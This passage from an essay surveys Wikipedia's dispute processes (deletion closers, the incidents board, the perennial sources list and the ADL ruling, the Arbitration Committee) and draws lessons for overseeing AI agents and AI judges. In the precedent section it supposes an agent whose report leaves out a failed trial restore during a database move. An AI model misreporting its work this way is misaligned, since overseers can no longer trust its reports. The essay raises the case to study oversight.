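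The first vote is a good predictor of the result. When the first voter wanted to keep the article, the closer kept it 62.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% across all discussions. When the first voter wanted to delete it, the closer deleted it 84.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% overall. Earlier researchers called this herding, meaning that later voters follow early ones. Mayfield and Black point out that articles worth keeping may instead attract early votes to keep them. They could not separate the two explanations with their data, partly because they did not analyze the articles. An experiment could separate them by having participants vote before seeing anyone else's vote.

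In this study, a vote counts as successful if it matches the closer's decision. This measure is reasonable for studying what persuades closers, but it can't show when a closer is wrong. Gao and Ji compare closers' decisions with the majority, which doesn't measure accuracy either.

Lam, Karim and Riedl (2010) came closer to measuring accuracy. According to Mayfield and Black's summary, they searched 158,000 discussions from 2005 to 2009 for decisions that had not lasted, meaning that somebody re-created a deleted article or nominated a kept one for deletion again. Larger groups made better decisions by this measure, as did groups that mixed newer and more experienced editors. Bias in the administrator who closed the discussion could lower the quality of decisions, but recruiting participants did not, even though it produced biased groups.

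That last result is the best evidence here that the closer affects accuracy as well as the outcome. But whether a decision lasts is an imperfect measure of whether it was correct. A singer who was not notable in 2006 may have a hit in 2008, and a new article will then count against a deletion that was correct at the time. A wrongly deleted article on an obscure chemist may never return because nobody cares enough to rewrite it. The measure therefore works best for subjects that people follow.

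### Bias that enters before the closer

Closers see only the articles that somebody nominates. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) followed nearly two million biographies on the English Wikipedia, of which 84,366 went to a deletion discussion. Women were the subjects of 20% of all biographies but 25% of those nominated.

To account for how long each article had existed, they modeled the rate of nomination at age *t* as λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) exp(β*x* + …), where λ₀(*t*) is a baseline rate and *x* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The remaining terms cover whether the person was living, dead or historical and how old Wikipedia was when the article appeared. They estimated β at 0.23. Since e^0.23 is about 1.26, among biographies that had survived to a given age, women's were nominated at a rate about 26% higher than comparable men's.

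Administrators deleted 45.9% of the women's biographies nominated for deletion and 52.4% of the men's, and discussions that ended in deletion took longer when the subject was a woman. Huq and Ciampaglia think that editors nominate women's biographies too hastily and that the discussions partly correct this. By their raw counts, the correction is incomplete, because deletion discussions removed about 2.4% of all the women's biographies in the data and 2.0% of the men's. Discussions could also end with a biography being merged into another article or its title being redirected there. About 20% of the women's biographies merged or redirected in this way went to an article about a man, while fewer than 2% of the men's went to an article about a woman.

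Huq and Ciampaglia had no independent measure of who deserved an article. They infer bias from differences in timing and outcome, but women's and men's biographies may differ in ways the model leaves out. Their data also lack 68% of all articles nominated for deletion, many of which were not biographies, though some probably were. Even so, the study shows a serious weakness in auditing only the final decision. Someone who compared closers' deletion rates for men and women would conclude that the process slightly favored women, and would miss the faster nominations. In AI oversight, the equivalent of nomination is the filter that selects which outputs reach the judges, so an auditor should also check some outputs that nobody flagged.

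### What an auditor can count

These studies suggest five things to record about anybody who decides disputes, including an AI judge. Each needs something to compare it with.

| Measure | Compare it with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions made by each decider | Earlier periods, and the number of deciders still active | Poor judgment by a decider with a small share |
| Override rate | Rates for other deciders on randomly assigned cases | Cases with too few votes to override |
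| Direction of overrides | The number of majorities on each side | A bias that the voters share |
| Decisions with a stated reason | The arguments that participants made | Reasons that the decider made up afterwards |
| Reversals on review | The number of appeals | Mistakes that nobody appealed |

Counting is easy on Wikipedia because the discussions are public, and *WiDe-analysis* (2024) presents software that automates much of the analysis of deletion debates. Reversals are the hardest of the five to interpret. As with requests for comment, a low number of reversals may only mean that the losing side gave up. A bad decision may also go unnoticed when the nominator was the only participant, whereas participants in a discussion with 180 people will notice one.

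An auditor can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed, and asking a second decider to rule on them without seeing the first result. This would mean a lot of extra reading for volunteers, but AI judges can do it easily, as long as the second judge is not a copy of the first.

The auditor also needs the material that the decision was about. After an administrator deletes an article, only administrators can read its text, so Gao and Ji could study the discussions but not the articles. For *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia*, Gelley (2013) collected articles deleted without a discussion by checking the list of candidates about every 12 minutes and saving each page before it was deleted. Of the 1,386 articles that stayed, 34% had at least two references, compared with 9% of the 2,495 deleted ones, which suggests that many of the deletions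 were justified.

Here, resemblance to surviving articles is a proxy for a correct decision. This favors articles that have had time to grow, and editors had nominated 47% of the deleted ones for deletion within ten minutes of their creation. The differences shrank but remained when Gelley compared pages of similar age. This checking required the saved copies, so a developer that wants to audit its judges should keep the outputs they reject and the logs the judges saw.

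## Noticeboards: open complaint boards and whether people accept their rulings

Wikipedia relies mostly on complaints, rather than audits, to find bad decisions, and editors post many of these complaints on noticeboards. The administrators' noticeboard for incidents takes complaints about how editors behave, and the reliable sources noticeboard takes questions about whether a publication is trustworthy enough to cite. Almost anyone can comment on either. The incidents board handles each quarrel separately, while the sources board has built up a public list of its rulings, which editors apply across the encyclopedia.

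### Reporting an editor

The instructions on Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard for incidents reserve it for urgent incidents and chronic behavioral problems. An editor files a report by starting a new section and describing the problem, ideally with links to the edits in question, and must also leave a notice on the accused editor's talk page. The accused editor and anyone else can then reply. According to Wikipedia's essay on behavior that disrupts dispute resolution, most boards encourage uninvolved editors to join in because they bring a fresh view. Unlike reports on the informal boards, a report here can end in a sanction such as a block, which any editor can argue for but only an administrator can impose.

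Nobody has to rule on a complaint, though. If its section goes 72 hours without a new comment, a bot archives it, whether or not an administrator has acted. If none has, the reporter has no ruling to appeal and the accused editor has not been cleared. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, does not say how many complaints end this way in its report on the board.

### What users of the incidents board think of it

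That report, *Reporting Problems* by Sinders, Poore and Earley, describes a 2017 survey that received 136 responses. According to Zarasophos in *Admin reports board under criticism*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, 27% of respondents were satisfied with how the board handled reports and 73% were dissatisfied. Those figures add up to 100%, but Sinders and colleagues found that men and women alike split fairly evenly between satisfied, dissatisfied and neither. Zarasophos probably counted the neutral answers as dissatisfied.

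The respondents disliked how the board worked in practice more than the idea of it. About half agreed with the general process, even though 62.5% sometimes or frequently disagreed with the outcome of cases. About half said discussions were rarely or almost never focused and neutral.

Many complained about cliques. An administrator with more than ten years' experience wrote that groups of users show up to defend terrible editors. Others wrote that popular editors escape penalties a newcomer would get, or that administrators are biased. The people who comment on an open board set the tone of the discussion, and established editors have more friends who might join in.

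Reports can also backfire on the person who makes them, which editors call a boomerang. No rule limits a discussion to the conduct reported, so other editors can search the reporter's history for faults. This can be justified, because some reporters did start the fight, but one respondent had put up with harassment to avoid such a search. More than half of respondents had held back a report because they expected the board to handle it badly. Eleven of the 16 women, and about 40% of the men, had stayed away from the board at some point for fear of retribution.

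An AI developer could unintentionally create the same fear. If a reviewer flags a colleague's agent and the developer responds by auditing the reviewer's past verdicts, other reviewers will notice and may worry that flagging an agent would get them audited too.

The board's reputation depended heavily on the kind of case. Almost three-quarters of respondents thought it handled copyright violations well, and two-thirds said the same of impersonation accounts. More than half thought it handled long-running disputes between users poorly. One respondent wrote that the board "does black-and-white very well." So it seems to work best on cases where competent people would agree anyway, and worst on contested judgments.

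All of these figures come from people who chose to answer the survey. The Foundation invited editors who had recently used the board and also advertised the survey publicly. Of the 136 respondents, 100 said they had edited for more than five years. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, while editors whom the board had driven off Wikipedia probably never saw the invitation. Sinders and colleagues warn that the survey is not scientific. The ranking of case types is probably more reliable than the overall level of satisfaction, since dissatisfied respondents would tend to rate every type lower.

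Given a list of possible changes, 59% of survey respondents chose structured reports and 35% chose a mixture of public and private reporting, while 26% thought the board was fine as it was. In the written answers, many asked for moderators or clerks who would keep discussions on topic without deciding the case. Private reports might reduce the fear of retribution, but one respondent worried that they would lead to secret trials.

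Blue Rasberry, an editor who commented on Zarasophos's article, thought the survey had missed a more basic problem. The Foundation handles serious threats of violence, and volunteers are happy to settle disputes about editing. Harassment that is frightening but ambiguous fits neither category and ends up on the incidents board, where nobody is trained to deal with it. The board would need somewhere to send such cases, which clerks and forms would not provide.

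The Foundation also asked the Harvard Negotiation and Mediation Clinical Program for advice. According to Zarasophos's summary, the program found that Wikipedia's reporting systems fail to turn precedents into standards, so editors repeatedly negotiate very similar cases. The program wanted to replace the noticeboards with one central system. Editors on the sources board, however, had already found a way to reuse their decisions.

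### A public list of rulings

When a formal question is raised on the sources board, editors usually choose among four ratings for a publication: generally reliable, usable with additional considerations, generally unreliable, or deprecated. Editors generally may not cite a deprecated source for facts. Contested questions go through a request for comment, which a closer ends in the usual way.

Since 2018 editors have recorded the results on the perennial sources list, which gives each source a rating, a short summary and links to the discussions. An editor who wants to remove a citation to a tabloid can point to the tabloid's entry instead of arguing about its reliability from the beginning. However, *Perennial sources list*, Wikipedia's article on the list, explains that a good rating does not approve a source for every use and a bad one does not require editors to remove the source on sight.

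Rulings on one source also influence rulings on others. In 2017 editors formally deprecated a source for the first time, the British newspaper the Daily Mail, citing its reputation for poor fact-checking and fabrication. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, editors who propose a new deprecation usually borrow language from the closing summary of the Daily Mail discussion. In 2018, for instance, editors deprecated the American political site Occupy Democrats "à la the Daily Mail", in the words of Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

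This board can probably set precedents more easily because its cases repeat. Many articles cite the same newspaper, whereas disputes between editors rarely repeat exactly. Disputes about AI agents include both kinds. Whether a certain test is a trustworthy measure of honesty will come up every time somebody cites the test, but what one agent knew when it wrote one report may never come up again.

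### The Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League, or ADL, is an American Jewish organization that campaigns against antisemitism and tracks hate groups. For years Wikipedia's perennial sources list rated it generally reliable. *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?*, an article on the blog The Wikipedian, traces that rating to a request for comment and quotes a caution from 2020 that some editors considered the ADL biased on Israel and Palestine. But in an archived thread on the sources board, the editor who called for a new look at the rating suspected that it rested on a handful of informal discussions. Either a request for comment or informal discussions would have been enough to put a source on the list, since a discussion can count as significant when only two editors have commented on the source.

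In April 2024 an editor called Loki opened a request for comment on the ADL's reliability. It had separate parts for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, antisemitism and the ADL's database of hate symbols, because the answers might differ. The discussion ran into June and reached more than 650 comments and nearly 67,000 words.

Loki argued on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard that the ADL often acted as a pro-Israel lobbying group, and that this compromised its reporting of facts about people who disagreed with it. Other critics pointed to the ADL's announcement that antisemitic incidents in the United States rose by about 360% in the three months after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, compared with a year earlier. The new total included 1,317 rallies, of a kind the ADL had not necessarily counted before. CNN first reported the larger figure and later added that the rise was 176%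 without the rallies. By these figures, the rallies made up about 40% of the new total.

The ADL's defenders replied that it had called the data preliminary and disclosed that they included rallies, so a careful writer could still use the data. One of them, BilledMammal, argued that the critics disagreed with the ADL's opinions but had not identified any false statements, and that Wikipedia's rules allow biased sources. BilledMammal added that leading newspapers still relied on the ADL, so Wikipedia would be taking a fringe position if it stopped.

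Some of the disagreement came from slips or loose reading, which editors could check. One critic cited a news report that the ADL had accused a student group, without evidence, of giving material support to Hamas. BilledMammal read the ADL's letter and replied that the ADL had only asked universities to investigate whether local chapters had done so. The argument over rallies was harder to settle because both sides had read the same numbers but disagreed about whether an anti-Zionist rally is an antisemitic incident, which depends on what antisemitism means.

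Three editors closed the discussion jointly, and The Signpost's *In the media* (2024) reprints their statement. They found a clear consensus that the ADL was generally unreliable on the conflict, and they extended this finding to topics where antisemitism and the conflict overlap, such as calling pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic. They found too little argument against the ADL on antisemitism elsewhere, so they treated it as roughly reliable there. They accepted the database as evidence that a symbol exists, but not for complex details such as the symbol's history. They also explained that more editorial review and named authors would answer most of the objections, which gave the ADL a way to earn a better rating.

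The ADL rejected the ruling. Jonathan Greenblatt, its chief executive, called Wikipedia's process "a bit of a black box". He had a point, because although anyone could read every comment, few outsiders will read 67,000 words. He also objected to who had decided, and argued that people should listen to Jewish groups about what antisemitism is. A longer explanation of the ruling would not have answered that objection. Forty-three Jewish organizations asked the Foundation's board to overturn the decision, and the Foundation replied that volunteers, not its board, control Wikipedia's content.

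News reports made the ruling sound broader than it was. Several outlets grouped the ADL with the National Enquirer, which Wikipedia has deprecated. The Wikipedian considers HuffPost and Rolling Stone better comparisons, because editors trust them on some subjects and not on others. CNN reported that editors had overwhelmingly called the ADL unreliable on antisemitism, although by one count partway through the discussion, a little over half leaned toward some form of reliability. The timing may have contributed to the confusion, because the closers ruled on the conflict first and on antisemitism later.

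### When precedent helps

More than 1,200 Wikipedia articles cited the ADL. Suppose, to simplify, that the same rating is right for all of them and that editors choose it 80% of the time. If different editors decided separately for each of 1,200 articles, they would get about 240 wrong. A single ruling would have an 80% chance of being right for every article and a 20% chance of being wrong for every article, so the expected number of errors is still 240. Precedent saves a great deal of work here, but it does not improve accuracy, and it creates a risk of getting every article wrong at once.

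Reusing rulings from a list improves accuracy if people spend some of the effort it saves on making each ruling more carefully. If a long discussion raises the chance of a correct rating from 80% to 90%, the expected number of errors falls from 240 to 120. A listed ruling from a two-person discussion is applied just as widely, but without that extra care.

A ruling can be right for the cases people discussed and wrong for others it covers. In 2019, Wikipedia editors deprecated a group of sources associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the television channel 112 Ukraine, which nobody had explicitly discussed. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors noticed this in 2020, discussed the channel itself and gave it the milder rating of "generally unreliable".

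An error like this can last because editors who trust an entry have no reason to check the source again, and the entry looks more settled each time they apply it. The old entry on the ADL at least recorded the minority's doubts, so later editors could see where the rating was weakest.

Suppose a developer keeps such a list, and the overseers of the database move decide that the agent's report was dishonest because it left out the failed trial restore. That ruling is a good precedent for the next agent that hides a failed backup, but a poor one for an agent that leaves out a failed spelling check. An AI judge that receives only the entry "omitted step: dishonest" may treat the two alike. If the entry also explains that the omission hid a risk to customer data, the judge has a basis for telling them apart. The developer should also let people reopen a precedent when they bring new evidence,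 and check a few old ones at random even if nobody asks.

### Fair procedure and favorable outcomes

The ADL might have found Wikipedia's procedure less opaque if the ruling had gone its way. Researchers have to vary procedures and results independently to separate approval of one from approval of the other, as Pan and colleagues did in their experiment with Facebook decisions. Among their 93 participants, each one-point increase in agreement with the decision, on a five-point scale, raised perceived legitimacy by 1.87 points, about as much as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel.

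Expert panels did not clearly reduce negative reactions among people who disagreed with the decision, though a sample this small could have missed a modest effect. About half of participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four deciders, but slightly more people called it the least trustworthy than called it the most trustworthy.

Two features of the experiment probably made outcomes look more important than they usually are. Pan and colleagues chose posts on which people disagreed strongly, and one of the five questions in their legitimacy score asked whether participants were satisfied with how the process handled the decision, which is close to asking whether they liked the result. That question can't explain the whole effect, because the results were consistent when the researchers analyzed each question separately.

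*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that when people cannot agree on which decision is correct, legitimacy has to come from good explanations and a fair process in which users take part. Pan and colleagues did not test this, because their participants were bystanders. The ruling in the ADL dispute came with long explanations and followed an open discussion, but the ADL still rejected it. That is only one case, however, and the ADL was the subject of the discussion. The editors who argued in its favor may have felt differently about the result.

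Letting people challenge a decision can even make it seem less legitimate. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. Agreement with the outcome again had the most consistent effect. Algorithmic decisions that users could contest seemed most legitimate when they matched the users' preferences, but significantly less legitimate when they didn't. Perhaps being able to challenge a decision reminds people that it could have gone differently.

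Procedure looks more important when people choose a system before they know what it will decide about them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two AI hiring systems. They varied every feature independently, including the share of qualified applicants that a system wrongly rejected. The table gives the average change in a job seeker's chance of choosing a system.

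| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Applicants can ask for human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
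| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. No applicant had won or lost yet, so disappointment with a result could not affect their choices. However, the choices were hypothetical, and applicants did not have to spend time or money on the features, whereas real appeals take time.

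The value job seekers placed on an appeal changed by less than three percentage points between systems that wrongly rejected 10% and 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. They may care about being heard for its own sake, or they may doubt that a system with so many errors would run a good appeal. Wang and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

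People can also prefer human or expert decision-makers in general but disagree with their decisions in actual cases. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how 863 registered users, an AI system and professional moderators judged the same uncivil comments from an American publisher's sites. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments, and their choices were closer to the AI's than to the professionals'. The comparison is loose because the AI chose only whether to publish a comment before or after human review, while the moderators made the final decision. Still, if people accept rulings because they agree with the outcomes, these users might say in a survey that they prefer professionals, yet object to more of the professionals' rulings than to the AI's.

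A developer should therefore ask overseers to rate a procedure before they know the ruling and again afterwards, separating the ratings of those who won from the ratings of those who lost. A good rating would not show that the procedure corrects mistakes. Applicants in the hiring experiment valued an appeal without knowing whether it ever changed a decision, so a developer could get the same approval by offering an appeal that never changes one.

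## The Arbitration Committee: the last level of appeal

When administrators and other editors cannot settle a complaint about someone's behavior, an editor can take it to the Arbitration Committee. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales set up the committee in 2003 because some editors kept undoing each other's work and nothing milder had stopped them. In *Canceling Disputes*, Grisel (2023) quotes him describing its job as the "difficult and painful and regrettable task of banning someone from editing".

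The committee rules only on conduct, so it ends disputes without deciding who was right about the subject. Researchers disagree about how fairly it does this.

### Judging behavior and leaving the article alone

Hoffman and Mehra (2009), in *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder*, describe a dispute over whether the article on Charles Darwin should mention that he and Abraham Lincoln were born on the same day. The editors went through two polls, comments from outside editors and a request for mediation before reaching the committee, where they submitted more than 30,000 words of evidence. The arbitrators banned two editors for a month for failing to cooperate and barred one of them from articles about Darwin or Lincoln. They formally thanked a third editor for counseling one of the banned editors. They did not rule on whether the article should mention the shared birthday, and the other editors were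 free to continue debating it.

The polls and the request for mediation had to come first. Wikipedia's arbitration requests page, *Arbitration/Requests*, describes arbitration as a last resort and warns that the committee will decline premature requests. Courts often have a similar requirement, which lawyers call exhaustion. The rule saves the arbitrators' time and gives them a long public record of how each editor behaved. But according to Grisel, typical cases drag on for months or years before they reach the committee, and someone facing harassment may leave Wikipedia before then. An AI developer that copied the rule would need an exception for urgent disputes, such as one about an agent that is already working on customers' data.

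Judging an editor's conduct can require a small judgment about content. In a case about the history of Jews in Poland, the committee confirmed that manipulating sources is a matter of conduct, according to Wikipedia's article *Arbitration Committee*, and it barred three editors from the topic. To find out whether an editor misrepresented a book, an arbitrator has to compare the article with the book, but can leave open whether the book is right.

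### The fifth Palestine–Israel case

In January 2025 the committee closed its fifth case on Palestine–Israel articles, one of the most bitterly disputed subjects on Wikipedia.

A case normally begins with a request. The person who files it explains the dispute in at most 500 words and 50 diffs, links that each show what one edit changed. Other editors can add statements of up to the same length, each in a separate section and addressed to the arbitrators rather than to other editors. Clerks, volunteers who keep the pages in order, usually collapse statements that run too long. The case opens once votes to accept it outnumber votes to decline it by four, or once a majority of arbitrators vote to accept it.

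*Conflict and Control*, a study of 1,483 cases proposed from 2004 to 2023, found that the committee's likelihood of accepting a case was associated with the standing of the person who filed the request. Grisel counted 524 decided cases up to July 2020, so the committee seems to accept somewhat more than a third of proposed cases. Experienced editors may write better requests and know which steps have to come first. The arbitrators may also trust names they recognize. Either would put newcomers at a disadvantage before anyone has looked at the evidence.

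Once a case is open, editors submit evidence, and the limit for the people named as parties rises to 1,000 words and 100 diffs. Bri (2024) reported in *Palestine-Israel articles 5* for The Signpost that editors had until December 14, 2024 to submit evidence in the fifth case. One submission analyzed 12 convoluted threads from the Zionism article's talk page and presented them as representative of the whole topic's problems. In the week-long workshop that followed, anyone, including parties and arbitrators, could suggest wording for the decision and criticize it. An arbitrator whom Grisel quotes compared talking on these pages to having a philosophical discussion in the middle of a riot.

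Word limits restrict how much each person can submit to a case, but not how many people can submit. At least thirty editors made preliminary statements in an earlier case about drug prices. Under the current limits, thirty people could submit 15,000 words in total, while an accused editor would have 1,000 words of evidence to respond with and would have to request more. One of Grisel's interviewees said that some editors also post just before the deadline so that nobody can reply.

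After the workshop, the arbitrators draft a proposed decision that sets out the principles that apply, findings about what particular editors did, and remedies. They vote on each item separately. They had aimed to finish the fifth case by January 11. They closed it on January 23 with eight indefinite topic bans, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025). A topic ban forbids someone to edit anything about a subject, whereas a site ban excludes them from Wikipedia altogether.

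Six of the eight banned editors were pro-Palestinian and two were pro-Israel, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. These numbers can't show whether the committee favored a side, because that depends on how many editors on each side had broken the rules.

The arbitrators also considered a site ban for one editor but rejected it by 8 votes to 6, as Bri (2025) reported in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*. A majority then agreed on a suspended ban. If the committee received a complaint about that editor within twelve months, it could impose the ban by a quick vote, without opening a new case.

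The committee also approved a sanction called the balanced editing restriction. An editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30-day period to pages about the conflict, so anyone who wants to make 50 such edits must make at least 100 elsewhere. The rule applies equally to both sides, and an administrator can enforce it by counting edits, without judging what the pages should say. It should work well against people who edit only about the conflict, though a determined editor could presumably get around it by making trivial edits to other pages.

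In April 2025 the committee banned two more editors from the site for misconduct elsewhere on the internet, as Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* reported. Asked why one editor had received only a topic ban, an arbitrator replied that the choice of remedy is "ultimately a vote where each Arb may have a different reason." The committee can therefore agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it, and such a ruling gives little guidance for the next case.

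Sometimes the committee cannot give its reasons. During the fifth case, it was also considering another in private because much of the evidence was confidential. In July 2025, it announced on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard that an employee of the Wikimedia Foundation had made mass use of checkuser, a tool that reveals the IP addresses behind accounts. The Foundation had explained why in confidence, and the committee apologized to editors for being vague. Disputes inside AI developers will often involve unpatched security flaws or customers' data, so the developers would also be unable to give their reasons for some rulings.

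### Elections, recusal and workload

Editors have to take such rulings on trust, and elections give them some reason to. Each December, editors elect some of the committee's fifteen members for terms of one to three years. An editor who dislikes a ruling can vote against the arbitrators who supported it. But an arbitrator who wants another term needs votes, and so may hesitate to rule against an editor who knows many of the voters.

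Wikipedia's arbitration policy expects arbitrators to recuse themselves, or step aside from a case, if they have significant personal involvement in the dispute or with one of the parties. Routine dealings with a party do not usually count. An editor can ask an arbitrator to step aside and, if the arbitrator refuses, can ask the whole committee to rule on it. This test is weaker than the advice for closers, which describes the ideal closer as somebody who doesn't care about the outcome. A stricter test might leave nobody to hear some cases, because people win election to the committee by being active on Wikipedia for years, and in that time they come across most of the other active editors. Senior staff at an AI developer would likewise know the teams whose agents they had to judge.

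In *Decision Making in the Self-Evolved Collegiate Court*, Konieczny studied whether factors such as nationality and experience affect how arbitrators decide. Demographic factors made little difference, and arbitrators did not seem to decide differently while they were new to the job. There was some evidence that they avoid conflict. Time mattered more than in most traditional courts. The members are formally equal, but some are much more active and so have more influence. Giving every member time to read the whole case might therefore change the committee's decisions, but a better balance of nationalities probably would not change them much.

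### Enforcement by administrators

The committee leaves most enforcement to administrators. When someone breaches a ruling, another editor can report it on an enforcement page, where uninvolved administrators decide what to do. In subjects the committee has designated as contentious topics, administrators can also sanction editors who were not named in any case, provided they knew about the designation.

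A case on Indian military history, which closed in July 2025, shows how much work this arrangement leaves to administrators. The arbitrators issued five topic bans, three admonishments and one reminder to nine named editors. The bans had no end date, but the editors could appeal them after twelve months. The arbitrators also made the whole of South Asia a contentious topic and let administrators on the enforcement page extend limits on new accounts to further subjects for up to a year. They encouraged administrators to ban people from a narrow subject before a broad one.

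Administrators use these powers regularly. An arbitrator counted 28 enforcement sanctions in the public log for the first three weeks of November 2025, whereas in early December no request for a new case was open. Another administrator can't undo a formal enforcement sanction on their own, as they could an ordinary block, so the affected editor has to appeal. In return, the administrator who imposes the sanction must record it in the log, where others can check it. Editors can also appeal to the committee. In 2025, for example, the committee replaced one editor's site ban with a topic ban on the Arab–Israeli conflict after an appeal, according to its noticeboard.

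Administrators can also ask the committee what a rule means. In November 2025 one of them noticed that the duty to log sanctions conflicted with a new privacy policy, because logging a block on an IP address could reveal who was behind a temporary account. The arbitrators gave different answers. One said such blocks usually needed no log entry, another thought that logging them worked fine, and a third suggested rewriting the rule. Although they disagreed, the request brought an unclear rule to the people who could change it. A developer whose AI judges apply a senior panel's rulings needs a similar channel, so that the judges can ask about unclear rules instead of guessing.

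### Who gets the lighter sanctions

Hoffman and Mehra coded more than 250 of the committee's opinions from copies printed in July 2008, recording the misconduct the arbitrators found and the remedies they ordered. The remedies were highly correlated with the misconduct and did not depend on the content of the dispute. Hoffman and Mehra concluded that the committee excludes people who behave especially badly or try to hide their biases, and keeps ordinary rule-breakers who still want to improve articles.

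Remedies that match the findings do not prove that the committee was even-handed, because the same arbitrators decided both. If an editor's friends persuaded the committee to leave a finding out of its decision, the remaining findings and remedies would still match.

Grisel examined whether an editor's standing affects the remedy the committee imposes. He ranked the remedies by severity in all 524 cases the committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020. He measured standing by the number of edits each party had made to pages about Wikipedia's policies and governance, and counted edits to the attached talk pages separately. The median party had made 1,170 edits to the pages and 218 to the talk pages. From admonishments up to site bans, parties who received harsher remedies tended to have made fewer of these edits.

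*Centralization and the Impact of Community Stature on English Wikipedia's Dispute Resolution Process* (Narayan, 2025) found something similar in 203 cases from 2008 to 2024. Users of higher standing were more likely to receive warnings, while less experienced users tended to receive more bans. Most people who commented on cases had done so before, and they had been contributing for much longer than the average editor.

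The two studies disagree about warnings, however. In Grisel's data, people who received warnings had low edit counts, and he found a consistent trend only when he left warnings out. He attributes this to established editors knowing the rules and seldom needing a warning. Narayan may have counted admonishments as warnings, which would remove the disagreement, or the committee may have changed. If Narayan's 203 cases are all the cases from 2008 on, more than 300 of Grisel's 524 date from before 2008, when Wikipedia was young and few people had had time to build a long record.

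### Protection, good behavior or earned leniency

Grisel reads the pattern as evidence that well-connected editors use their allies to escape sanctions. But these editors may also break fewer rules, or less serious ones. The committee could then treat everyone alike and still ban fewer of them, just as two closers with identical standards can have different deletion rates if one takes easier cases.

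A third possibility is that the arbitrators give people credit for useful work. One told Grisel that they ask whether an editor is a "net positive" for the encyclopedia. This is unfair if sanctions are meant as punishment, because two people who did the same thing should then get the same sanction. But it can be fair if sanctions are meant to protect the encyclopedia, because losing somebody who has written five hundred good articles does more harm than losing somebody who has written none.

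Part of the pattern may also come from how Grisel counted. He took the numbers from XTools, a website that normally gives an editor's total to date, and he doesn't mention stopping the count at the date of each case. If he included later edits, the sanctions themselves affected the counts. For example, suppose two editors each had 1,000 governance edits when their cases closed. The one with a site ban will probably stay at 1,000, while the one with an admonishment can add 300 a year and have 4,000 ten years later. The ban would then seem to have gone to the editor of lower standing, although the two had equal standing when their cases closed. Counting only the edits made before each case would fix this, which is possible because Wikipedia keeps the date of every edit.

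Telling the three explanations apart would require information about the offenses that does not come from the committee. Outside readers could rate how serious the edits were, with the usernames removed. With those ratings, the explanations predict different results.

| Editors to compare | If allies protect them | If they behave better | If past work earns leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offense, higher or lower standing | Lighter sanctions for higher standing | No difference | Lighter sanctions for higher standing |
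| Same offense and past work, more or fewer supporters in the case | Lighter sanctions with more supporters | No difference | No difference |
| Same offense and supporters, more or less work on articles | No difference | No difference | Lighter sanctions with more work |

Editors' later behavior would also be useful evidence. If leniency toward well-connected editors reflects a reasonable expectation that they will contribute well, those who were only admonished should cause no more trouble later than obscure editors given the same sanction. Researchers would need to look for that trouble in the edits themselves, because fewer people may dare to report a popular editor.

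For now, the best evidence about motives comes from Grisel's interviews with 28 people, including current and former arbitrators, parties to cases, people who had commented on cases and long-standing editors. Several people who had lost cases blamed cliques, but they had a reason to. Arbitrators have less reason to, so their remarks are stronger evidence. One admitted that the committee gives longtime contributors more leeway. Another said that it is very hard to go against enough people pushing the same way. The first remark sounds like arbitrators giving credit for past work, and the second like arbitrators responding to pressure. Both probably play some part, but none of these studies shows how large a part.

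Administrators do not fit the simplest version of Grisel's argument. The committee removed the powers of administrators who had a median of 2,738 governance edits, more than twice the median for all parties. A former arbitrator explained, "We don't want bad cops." But the committee rarely stops these administrators from editing. Wikipedians call this the Super Mario effect, because a hit turns Super Mario back into ordinary Mario but kills ordinary Mario. Similarly, an administrator who is sanctioned usually becomes an ordinary editor, while an ordinary editor can be banned.

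### Ending a dispute without saying who was right

According to Wikipedia's guide to arbitration, the aim is to "break the back" of a dispute. Grisel argues that the easiest way to do this is often to punish the side with fewer friends. One editor sanctioned by the committee told him that when ten people are in dispute with one, it is easier to censure the one than the ten. This restores peace whether or not the one was right, and other editors learn that they need friends. Wikipedia forbids canvassing, but several of Grisel's interviewees said that experienced editors know how to rally allies without getting caught.

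Hoffman and Mehra are more favorable because they think articles improve when people who disagree keep working on them. On this view, it makes sense to remove those who make this impossible and let the rest continue the discussion. The committee also lacks the knowledge to do much more. Its fifteen volunteers cannot be experts on subjects as different as Darwin, drug prices and Indian military history, but they can all see from the record that an editor reverted the same paragraph nine times in a day.

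Keeping content decisions away from the committee also gives groups with a cause less reason to seek seats on it. If the committee could decide what articles say, a group that won enough seats could rewrite the encyclopedia. Under the present rule, a biased committee can still do harm by banning the wrong people, but it has to ban them one at a time, and others can notice.

However, banning people also affects what articles say. Consensus depends on who turns up to argue, and eight active editors may be a large share of those who regularly edit a difficult subject. If the banned editors were right about the facts but behaved badly, the articles may get worse even though nobody decided to change their content.

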